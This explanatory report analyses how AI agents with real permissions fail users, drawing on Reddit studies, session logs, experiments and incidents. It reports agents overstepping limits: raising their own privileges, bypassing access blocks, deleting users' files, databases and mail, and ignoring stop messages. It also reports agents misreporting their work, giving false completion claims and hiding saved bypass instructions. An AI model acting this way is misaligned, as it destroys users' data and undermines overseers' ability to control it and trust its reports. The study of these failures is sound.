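# How AI agents fail with real permissions and users: repeated steps, abandoned work and partial completion

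## How an agent run works, and what changes outside a test

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Coding assistants that edit a user's files and email assistants that sort an inbox both work this way. This lets people delegate whole jobs instead of only asking for answers. According to an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025.

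Agents that do well in tests can still fail at delegated jobs in ways that have little to do with difficulty. They repeat a step needlessly, stop while work remains, or finish only some parts of a job. To define these failures, we need to know what happens during a run, and a routine job shows this best. Suppose a user tells an agent to go through all 80 files in a folder, fix the faults and list the changes. The run described below is invented, but *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a real case of the same size from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

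### Inside the loop

The user's sentence is a small part of the prompt, the text the model receives. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles this prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what it contains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask, the current working directory, and finally the user's message. At this point the prompt doesn't include the 80 files or their names.

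The model's reply is either a request for a tool call or a message to the user. Here the sensible reply is a request to list the folder. The harness runs the command, adds the 80 names to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The next reply might be a request to read the first file, followed by requests to edit it and run a check. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, describes a smaller job of this kind. The agent runs a set of tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It then writes a reply with no tool call, which ends the loop. Each round trip is one step, which Anthropic calls a "turn".

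Codex keeps every request to the model stateless, so nothing carries over from step 40 to step 41 except what the harness puts back into the prompt. The agent can "remember" that it has repaired file 12 only if the prompt includes some text about file 12.

The trace is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. The environment state is the actual condition of the files or, in other jobs, of inboxes, databases and accounts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a line in the trace saying that file 12 was repaired is evidence of the repair, but confirming it requires checking the file.

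Before a tool runs, the harness checks whether the agent may use it. These permissions determine what the agent's accounts and tools allow, which is seldom the same as what the user wants. Write access to the folder lets the agent repair file 12, but it also lets the agent erase it. Developers who use Anthropic's harness can approve some tools in advance, block others, and have a person decide on the rest. If a tool call is refused, the model gets a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The harness's restrictions may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox that restricts commands in Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools from other providers must enforce their own limits.

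By file 30 the prompt holds the instruction, the list of names, the text of thirty files, every edit and every test result. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its own output counts towards the limit. If each file needs a read, an edit and a check, the job takes about 240 tool calls, and the text may well not fit. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the run with a summary and continues from there, which is called compaction.

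Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. Suppose the user had told the agent to leave the "archive" subfolder alone. After a compaction at file 50, that instruction may be gone, while the permission to write to the subfolder remains. Developers can guard against this by keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. The risk grows with the length of the job. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes goals becoming less accurate as one summary replaces another. Compaction can also make the trace harder to interpret. Codex keeps an encrypted item after compaction, so a person reading the trace cannot fully check what context the model still had.

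### How a run ends

A run ordinarily ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's harness labels such a run a "success" and passes the model's closing text to the user. The label is based on the form of the reply, and the basic loop doesn't count the files, so a closing message after file 11 gets the same label as one after file 80 unless the developer has added a check that runs when the agent finishes. Bolin describes the closing message as the point where the work is complete from the agent's side, and adds that the message may also be a follow-up question. In both cases, control returns to the user.

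The harness can also end a run when it reaches a cap on the number of steps or the money spent, although both caps are off by default in Anthropic's software. One code sample in Anthropic's guide caps a bug fix at 30 steps. Under that cap, with one tool call per step, the 80-file job would use one step to list the files and 27 on the first nine, then stop after editing file 10 but before checking it.

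An error can end a run just as abruptly. Osmani describes an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours, hits an error on the next one and, without a saved checkpoint, has to start from scratch. A person may also cancel the run. In Anthropic's system, a run that ends on a limit or an error returns no final result text, so the user can at least tell that something is missing. The user can often resume the session with its earlier context restored.

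### The same job as a test and as real work

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method. To turn the 80-file job into a benchmark task, a designer plants known faults in the files and writes a fixed instruction. Anthropic proposes that the instruction be clear enough for two experts to independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. The designer also prepares a reference solution to prove that the task can be solved.

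Every attempt starts from a clean copy of the folder, because anything left over from an earlier attempt can raise or lower the score. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history of earlier attempts. If the task needs a user who answers questions, a second language model can play the part. The agent works until it stops or reaches the step limit, and then a grader, often a program, opens the files and tests them. The designer decides whether 11 repaired files out of 80 count as a failure or earn partial credit. Because a model's output varies between runs, the designer repeats the test several times, then deletes all the copies.

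In deployment, the folder belongs to someone. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work in a persistent workspace, where files, logs, permissions and tools remain after a run ends. Stale files, failed intermediate results and misleading partial outputs remain too. File 34 may therefore exist in two versions, one left over from last week's unfinished attempt. A colleague may also save a change to file 35 while the agent is editing it.

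The instruction is whatever the owner happened to type. Zhang and colleagues describe good delegation as a bounded objective with constraints, permissions, success criteria and an acceptable level of risk, but owners usually leave much of that unstated. Mittal and colleagues point out that people delegate in short, under-specified requests, which leave the agent considerable discretion over how to do the work.

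The accounts are live as well. If the agent can email the people who wrote the files about an odd passage, those emails reach real people, and restoring the folder does not unsend them. The owner may be asleep when the agent requests approval, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. Anthropic's harness has a mode that denies any tool that wasn't approved in advance, which may leave work undone. Another mode runs nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent cannot affect anything that matters. No grader checks the files at the end of the run. In its comparison of methods, Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback of monitoring live systems. The owner has to judge the result from the closing message, the folder and, if there is time to read it, the trace.

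Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a project that came close to this setting. Each agent had its own computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the other agents. The organisers set open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, and the agents pursued each for 20 to 80 hours, emailing strangers and selling goods to real customers. This realism left less room for experimental control. The project ran one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so Tekofsky treats the events as proof that certain behaviour can occur and makes no claim about what would happen in another run.

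According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried an email agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked. In her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction and deleted her mail without asking her to confirm, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. This is a single anecdote, and a test inbox differs from a real one in many ways, so it doesn't show which differences mattered. It is consistent with a remark by Mittal and colleagues that agents can pass developers' evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work.

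### Three failures, and how they differ from inability

A repeated step is an action the agent takes again although nothing has changed that would give it a different or useful result. Reading file 12 a fourth time is a repeated step if the file is unchanged and its text is still in the prompt. If compaction has removed the text, reading the file again is useful. Running the tests again after an edit is not a repeated step either, since the edit may have changed the outcome.

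An agent stops early when it ends or sets aside a task while there is still work it could do. Sending the closing message after file 11 is a clear example. An agent that turns from file 11 to renaming folders and never returns to the task has also stopped early, even though it is still working. If the harness cuts a run off at step 30, the agent has not stopped early, even if the folder ends up in the same condition.

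Partial completion is an outcome in which some required parts of the task are done and others are not. It can result from early stops, limits, crashes or small mistakes that add up over a long job. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 clean steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each file right 99% of the time would get all 80 files in the folder right in about 45% of runs (0.99⁸⁰). More than half of its runs would leave at least one file unrepaired, even if it never stopped early.

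An agent that skips file 12 because it lacks the password, or because the file has a fault that the model cannot diagnose, has not stopped early. In an early stop or a repeated step, the agent could have taken the next useful step but instead quit or redid an old one for no benefit. Mittal and colleagues draw a similar line in their study of 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They kept accounts of how an agent handled its task, such as false claims to have completed an action, and excluded outages and pure capability limits, such as failing to solve a coding problem. However, they judged agents by what the user expected, and included conduct such as exceeding the scope of a request, which can happen even when the agent finishes the job.

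Any claim about what an agent could have done is an inference, based mostly on the trace. If the agent read, edited and checked files 1 to 11 without trouble, file 12 is of the same kind, the permissions have not changed and some budget remains, inability is a poor explanation for stopping. The case is less clear after a compaction, which may have removed the list of 80 names from the prompt, leaving no text there to show that 69 files remain. I would still count this as an early stop, because the agent could have recovered the list with one tool call, but the harness would be partly responsible.

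One run can show all three failures. The agent repairs files 1 to 11, reads file 11 six more times without changing anything, and then writes that the review is finished. The extra readings are repeated steps, the closing message is an early stop, and the folder, with 11 files repaired and 69 untouched, is a partial completion. The closing message is also false, which is a separate fault. If the agent had admitted to stopping at file 11, the folder would be the same, but its owner would know that 69 files remained.

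## What users report, and how often

Outside tests, users are usually the first to see an agent fail, and many write about it online. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Some of these communities are about one coding product, such as Cursor or Claude. Others are about agents in general, or about running language models on one's own computer. The posts are mostly about programming because the communities the researchers found for writing, research and office work had fewer than 100 members and little activity.

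The first author read posts from each community until she had 15 that described a failure, then drafted failure categories from those 120 posts. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories, and she reviewed every candidate. The search added six categories and ended when a round found nothing new. The taxonomy, called MANDATE after the initials of its groups, has 23 categories in seven groups.

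A second model-based program, the classifier, then went through the whole collection. It flagged posts that described a specific incident, copied out the relevant passage and assigned a category. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 95 posts by hand. Averaged over the categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were right (its precision), but it found only 66% of the failures that the researchers had found (its recall). Recall over the whole collection may be lower, because the classifier had already tagged 70 of the 95 posts. Only the other 25 were drawn at random, so the check had little chance of catching failures in posts that the classifier had passed over.

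### What the complaints are about

The seven most reported categories account for 71% of all instances.

| Category in MANDATE | What the agent does | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Runs on without meaningful progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Breaks an explicit instruction about how to work | 863 | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the agreed plan or expected procedure | 763 | 11.5% |
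| Execution misrepresentation | Gives a false account of what it did | 679 | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than its progress warrants | 603 | 9.1% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Takes on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Premature termination | Stops, abandons or defers the task before it is complete | 301 | 4.5% |

These categories only partly match the failures defined earlier. Repeated steps count as unbounded or idle execution if the agent gets nowhere, and as resource inefficiency if it still finishes the job. Unbounded or idle execution also covers an agent that "thinks" for half an hour and does nothing. Premature termination is close to an early stop. Partial completion has no category because MANDATE classifies what agents do, not the state of the work they leave. Execution misrepresentation covers both false reports of completion and false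 accounts of how, or in what order, the agent did something.

Users complained about agents that ran on without progress more than three times as often as about agents that stopped early. This gap may reflect what users notice and report more than how often agents fail in each way. A stuck agent visibly uses up an allowance that its user has paid for, whereas an early stop can look like a finished job. The gap also depends on which communities were studied. Complaints about running on were most common among people who host smaller models on their own machines, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that such setups may be less stable. But one community about Anthropic's Claude supplied 46% of all the posts that described a failure, so self-hosted models can't be the whole explanation.

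The three categories about stopping and resources (unbounded or idle execution, resource inefficiency and premature termination) make up 29.0% of all instances, and their combined share grew by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month over the 18 months. In the same period, the share of adherence failures, which include broken instructions and departures from the plan, fell from 31.43% to 20.65%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users may have given them larger jobs, which left more room for waste. The growth could also follow from the drop in adherence failures. Shares add up to 100%, so when complaints about adherence become rarer, the other categories tend to gain share even if agents run on no more often than before.

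### Why a share of complaints is not a failure rate

Running on without progress accounts for 15.4% of complaints. This share can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs the same Reddit users started, or how many of those went well. A failure is also counted only if the user notices it, minds enough to write about it, and describes it clearly enough for the classifier to recognise it.

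The user may also be wrong about the cause. Someone who finds a job half done can't always tell whether the agent stopped early or hit a spending cap, and posts rarely include the full trace. Mittal and colleagues instructed the classifier to leave out doubtful cases, but its only evidence was the user's account.

They ran a separate study in July and August 2026 to measure frequency, which they had not intended the Reddit posts to do. The participants were 73 heavy users of agents, of whom 45% were software engineers and 32% were researchers. Each first described, without prompting, a time when an agent had let them down. They then read about five of the 23 categories, each with a scenario of roughly 150 words, and answered whether this had ever happened to them.

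Without prompting, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, the 73 people reported having experienced all 23 categories between them. The number of people who had experienced a category had no visible relation to how often people recalled it unprompted (a rank correlation, or rho, of −0.060, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation) or to its rank among complaints on Reddit (rho of 0.031).

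How often users complain about a problem can differ widely from how often they experience it. Of the 16 people who rated "over-positivity", meaning flattery or excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 participants had mentioned it unprompted, and it makes up only 1.3% of the Reddit instances. Exposure of private information makes up 2.5% of those instances, though only 1 of the 14 people who rated it had seen an agent do it. Users are probably more likely to post about a leak of customer names than about an excessive apology.

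The near-zero correlation comes from only 23 categories, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. Each category's experience figure also comes from only 14 to 17 people, which would further obscure a real relation. The result rules out a close match between Reddit reports and experience but not a loose one, which would still be too weak to convert 15.4% into a failure rate.

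Of the 17 people who rated the problem of agents running on without progress, 11 (65%) had experienced it. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%, and even this assumes a random sample of users, which the participants were not. "Experienced" means at least once, ever, so a person who starts 20 runs a day and has seen one agent get stuck counts the same as a person who sees it every week.

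### Counting from logged sessions

Measuring how often agents fail requires records that include the runs in which nothing went wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such records, from 20,574 coding-agent sessions in 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%.

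Inaccurate self-reporting, which includes claiming too early that work was successful, complete or ready, appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. That works out to about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, though the share of sessions affected must be smaller because one session can contain several episodes. If one session in a project contained an episode of any kind, the next session did too in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Two developers using the same agent could therefore form quite different impressions of it.

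Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer caught it and objected in the chat, so their figure omits any that a developer overlooked or quietly repaired. Developers who publish their logs are also mostly early adopters, and their sessions may not resemble ordinary use. The classification scheme has no category for stopping early or for continuing without progress. Tang and colleagues would have counted an early stop as inaccurate self-reporting if the agent had said it was finished, and might not have counted it at all if the agent had been honest.

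*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, also found evidence of false completion reports. In it, 41% of the developers said they often met agents that claimed completion while parts were missing or broken. Developers may judge "often" differently, and their answers depend on memory, which was poor among Mittal's participants when they had no prompt. Still, the survey asked directly about a described problem, as the scenarios did, and its result would be hard to explain if false completion reports were rare.

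The logs agree less well with the Reddit trends. Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. However, the share of episodes in which the agent broke an explicit constraint rose, while Reddit complaints about adherence fell. The two categories differ somewhat, since the Reddit one also includes poor plans and departures from good ones. People may also have stopped posting about a familiar annoyance while still correcting it in their sessions, but this can't be settled from either study. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also rose in the logs, but the rise was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. Command-line sessions had more of this failure and became more common, so the shift toward them may explain part of the increase.

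Collections of complaints also depend heavily on what their collectors were looking for. *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*, by the people who built the database rewardhacking.org, reports more than three thousand cases of "reward hacking", meaning that agents pursue whatever scored well in training instead of what the user wanted. Lebedel writes in *AI Agent Failures Are a Permissions Problem* that 43.4% of the database's 3,607 reports involve "overeagerness", or doing more than the user asked. The nearest MANDATE category, unsanctioned scope expansion, has 7.5%. Part of the gap arises because a report in the database can carry several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The categories also differ. A blog article on the same database, *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), names ten of its fourteen categories, and none of the ten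 is about stopping early or repeating steps. Reports of that kind may be in the catch-all category, which holds 43.1%. Lebedel's company sells software that limits what agents may do, so he has a commercial reason to stress overeagerness.

### Severity, and how easily users notice

How harmful these failures look depends just as much on the source. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues publicly disclosed incidents, and 87 of its 92 failures that no attacker had provoked did real harm. In the logged sessions, only 8.5% of episodes damaged code or any other part of a system, and the damage was hard to reverse in just 11 of 16,118 episodes. Most of this difference probably comes from selection, since failures that only waste a user's time rarely get into a public catalogue. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring failure rates from their records. The lower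 figure from the logs also needs caution, because it comes from sessions in which a developer was there to object. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as people leave agents to work for longer in the background.

Participants in the scenario study rated each failure from 1 to 5 on how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 categories, they tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (rho −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24. They rated premature termination at 2.35, significantly below the average of the other categories. They considered execution misrepresentation both serious and hard to notice.

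That pattern makes sense for the 80-file job, where the owner loses only some time if the agent admits it stopped early, but may send the unfinished folder to someone else if the agent falsely reports that it finished. However, the premature termination category mixes the two. In one of its three scenarios, the agent announced that it had completed a migration when core features were missing, so some raters were judging both an early stop and a false completion report.

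The ratings also reflect people's opinions about how noticeable failures are, and no one measured how often people caught them. Of the 365 ratings, 178 came from people who had never experienced the failure in question. These people tended to rate failures as more serious than people with experience did. Mittal and colleagues link this to research on risk, which finds that people give more weight to dangers they have read about than to ones they have lived through. Recruitment may have added to the effect, because all the participants were frequent users, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure.

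People can report only the failures they noticed. If an agent skips a file and nobody opens it, the owner will honestly answer that this has never happened to them. Categories of failure that participants considered easier to notice also tended to be ones that more of them had experienced (rho 0.46). Those failures may be more common, but the same correlation would appear if people missed many of the others. Figures for false completion reports that are based on users' experience are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

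Users can also give a low severity rating to a failure that wasted work and changed how they use agents. One participant had stopped an agent that was expanding its task, left its work unused, and from then on set limits on time and the number of attempts. The participant still rated the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again. Heavy users may come to see such losses as a normal part of using an agent.

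### Where research has looked

Mittal and colleagues also asked how much research exists on each failure. They used AI agents to search for seven signs of an established research field, such as heavily cited papers, surveys, shared benchmarks and workshops, and found 214 items across the 23 categories. Only 20 studied an agent acting for a user whose expectations mattered. Another 146 dealt with language models without such a user, and 48 did not involve language models. Almost every misrepresentation category had influential papers and benchmarks, but they scored a model's output in settings where no user's expectations mattered.

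If anything, there was less research on the failures that more participants had experienced (rho −0.46). Exposure of private information, which 1 of 14 had experienced, has one of the three best-established fields, which its potential harm justifies. Eleven of 17 had experienced an agent running on without progress. The search found three papers on ways to reduce this problem, none of which involved an agent working on a user's behalf. It may have missed others, partly because the problem has no agreed name. Separate groups call it an "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" or simply "agent loops".

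## What real accounts and real people add

Users' complaints seldom show what triggered a failure, but experiments and detailed case reports offer better evidence. Four conditions recur in them: obstacles such as refused access, data that existed before the agent started, actions with lasting effects, and people who are silent, vague or in conflict. The owner of a real account usually can't remove or control these conditions the way a test designer can.

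### Obstacles

When an agent can't read a file, the tool returns a short text message that the file doesn't exist, that the account isn't allowed to read it, or that the service has had too many requests and will refuse more for a while (a rate limit). An expired login can be harder to recognise, because some websites respond with their login page instead of an error. The agent could wait and retry, carry on with work that doesn't need the missing item, or stop and tell the user, but it often looks for another way to get the same result. That helps if someone has moved the file to another folder, but does harm if someone blocked access on purpose.

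In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often this search goes too far. They ran agents in a container, an isolated software environment where they could make chosen operations fail. The tasks were small, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a researcher's website. Four of the seven errors were local: a missing file, a program that lacked a component it needed, and two kinds of refused access. The other three occurred on the web: a page that didn't exist, a page without the requested details, and a rate limit. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them. For each error, a control version used the same task without the error.

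The researchers ran GPT-5 in four harnesses, including Codex, and ran a smaller version of the experiment with seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They also ran a pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. The websites were copies inside the container and the email tool only simulated sending, but the agents could reach the rest of the internet.

A language model then graded each trace for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour. Agents searched far beyond the task, read private material, contacted strangers, bypassed or weakened access controls, and gave false accounts of the outcome. Of 2,000 runs that encountered an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two each.

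The agents' final reports to users mentioned only 51% of these behaviours. Some of those left out were plans or failed attempts, which an agent might reasonably omit, but the reports also left out 41% of the behaviours that the agents carried out successfully.

The errors do seem to cause these failures, which the researchers call meltdowns. When they graded 406 successful runs without errors, they found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Human experts agreed with the grader on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked. A second model regraded 150 affected runs and agreed on whether a meltdown had occurred only 82% of the time, so the exact meltdown rate depends somewhat on the grader.

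The 64.9% rate also depends on which obstacles the agents met. Of the 912 GPT-5 runs with errors, 480 used the missing web page, and in those the agents contacted third parties 113 times. The missing software component led to only 6 behaviours of medium or high severity in 72 runs, and the incomplete web page to 4 in 72. If these two errors had made up a larger share of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been much lower. So 64.9% doesn't measure how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work, where many runs meet no error at all.

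An agent's permissions can differ widely from what the user wants. In one of two scenarios where agents were refused access, the container let the agent override the refusal without a password, as a carelessly configured computer might. Across both scenarios, GPT-5 agents raised their own privileges 66 times in 144 runs. The computer permitted this, but the user had only asked for the contents of a file.

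The harness made a large difference even with the same model. Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims in the GPT-5 runs, while the HAL harness accounted for 111 of the 192 cases of contacting third parties. More capable models didn't clearly do better. Five of the 13 behaviours became more frequent with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and giving GPT-5 more room to reason didn't reduce the number of meltdowns. Jha and colleagues suggest that the skill that gets a model past a harmless obstacle also gets it past a deliberate one. However, they had few runs for most models, and the trend comes from a single company's models.

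These runs often left the user's job undone as well. In one run, an agent had to fetch and analyse a data file, but the site kept returning a rate-limit error. The agent tried other routes, found the site owner's contact details, wrote to ask for the file and kept searching until time ran out. In another run, the agent received an ordinary web page instead of the data file it had requested. It read the page's code as if it were a table and reported the resulting nonsense as findings. A login page returned in place of a document could mislead an agent in the same way.

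Sometimes the harness restarts an agent that has sensibly decided to stop. In the Claude pilot, an agent was looking for a file that had never existed. It traced the missing file to what looked like a network block, then stopped and recorded what it had found. But it was running in a "goal" mode, in which the harness sends the agent back to work until it reaches the user's goal. Once restarted, the agent got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later runs would read. In its final answer, the agent disclosed the bypass but not the saved instructions.

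This kind of search can also create bigger problems than the one it was meant to solve. While Jha and colleagues were setting up the study, an agent that couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website went through the researcher's other public files. One contained dangerous questions from an AI safety benchmark. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the university administration and campus security eventually became involved.

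### Data that is already there

An agent receives only the parts of an inbox or customer database that its tools return, perhaps twenty messages or one order at a time, and has to decide how much to look up before acting. It can go wrong by looking up too little, or by taking in so much text that earlier instructions drop out of the context window.

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check before they act. They generated 285 tasks from procedural manuals in six domains, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. For each task, a program used the trace to check whether the agent made the tool calls the manual required, in the right order, and avoided those it forbade. Six models attempted every task five times.

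In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order and charge the difference to a stored payment method, but the order could no longer be changed. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the strongest model in this domain, looked up the customer, the order and both items, and correctly made no changes. Two smaller models looked up the order, skipped the items and went straight to modifying the order, also in all five attempts.

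Of 10,895 failed checks, 58% concerned a required tool call that the agent never made. Agents skipped lookups most often. In the airline tasks, Qwen3.6 never tried to change something before looking anything up, while the open model GPT-OSS did so in 31% of its attempts. All six models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, were small or medium-sized, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest agents behave.

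The amount of data in a real account can make an agent fail, as when Summer Yue's agent deleted mail from her real inbox in February 2026. By her own description, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. The agent may then have had a clean-up task and the ability to delete mail, but no rule about waiting.

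A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. A message can affect a run only after the harness adds it to the prompt, and the screenshot doesn't show whether or when that happened. The agent may have received her messages and continued anyway, or the messages may have been waiting in a queue. Either way, she couldn't stop the run from her phone.

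Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's article says the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says it archived or trashed hundreds of emails. *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The difference matters because archived mail still exists, and users can usually recover mail from the trash for a while.

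All three rely on Yue's posts, and so does the explanation that compaction removed her instruction. That explanation is plausible, since Anthropic warns developers of the same risk. Her agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. This safeguard protects an instruction only if the model treats it as important enough to save.

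If Yue's diagnosis is right, weeks of success in the smaller test inbox gave her little evidence of how the agent would behave in the real one, because she had seen it follow her instruction only while the instruction was in the prompt. An account without permission to delete would have protected her mail even after the instruction was gone, although the agent couldn't have carried out the deletions she later approved.

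### Effects that last

An agent usually receives much the same text after a destructive action as after a harmless one. Deleting temporary files and deleting family photographs may both return a short confirmation, or nothing. In a real account the loss remains, and the agent may carry on as if the step had gone well.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within days several developers reported that the Sol version had erased their data. Matt Shumer, an investor and the founder of an AI company, wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Nolan reports that Shumer had been running the agent with fewer safety restrictions than normal, and that it worked for more than an hour before he stopped it.

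Bruno Lemos, another developer, lost the production database of a live application. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked for a small set of test data so that he could try out the application on his own computer. The agent produced the data and tested the application, then began cleaning up data without being asked. In Nolan's version, the agent later said that the tests had deleted the database by mistake. In both accounts, the agent had already done what Lemos wanted when the database was deleted. He happened to have a backup from an hour earlier, so he lost far less than he would have without one.

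Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, responded that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found a common pattern (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting that stores the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

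Sottiaux didn't explain how the mix-up happened. The change to $HOME may not have carried over from one command to the next. In that case, a command to delete the folder at $HOME, meant to clear temporary files, would have deleted all the user's files.

That account fits Shumer's case, since he later wrote that he had lost his home directory. It fits Lemos's case poorly, because a live application's database wouldn't normally be in a developer's personal folder, and in both versions of his story the tests or the clean-up caused the loss. Sottiaux said only that the pattern was the most common. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even with the protections off. It promised extra safeguards and a fuller analysis, and said it would steer users toward safer permission settings.

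OpenAI had recorded similar behaviour before the release. 鹭羽 recounts an incident inside the company from GPT-5.6's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. A user asked the agent to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them in the place the user had named. It picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, ended the programs running on them and force-deleted working files. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

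After a "not found" message, the agent had good reason to ask which machines the user meant. According to 鹭羽, the card attributes the failure to the model's tendency to read instructions too loosely and treat deletion as allowed unless the user has forbidden it. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* cites the same card's finding that, in simulations before the release, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would neither expect nor accept than GPT-5.5 did, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval.

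None of this shows how often the model deletes files in ordinary use. Soon after the first posts, The Indian Express cautioned in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. OpenAI's statement has since settled whether the model was at fault in at least a few cases.

### People who are silent, vague or in conflict

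An agent also receives a person's request as text: the message, a display name, and whatever part of the earlier conversation the harness includes. It has to work out from this text who has authority over it, without the visual cues a new office assistant would have.

Shapira and colleagues tested six agents under these conditions in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and email account, and exchanged messages with people and other agents on the chat platform Discord. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, and many deliberately tried to make them fail.

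The eleven case studies are evidence that certain failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. The setup was also riskier than OpenClaw recommends. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the agents are not meant for several users at once, and people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to the agents' chat channels.

Some trouble came from well-meant but vague instructions. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The owner didn't specify that one reply per message was enough, which a person would have understood, and the agent kept sending people new replies to emails it had already answered. It took several days of revision to find a rule that worked, which was to reply only to unread mail.

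In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file, then to monitor the file for signs that it was out of date. The researcher designed the request to cause a loop, since each check would change the file. Ash started two background programs with no condition for ending and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left both programs running.

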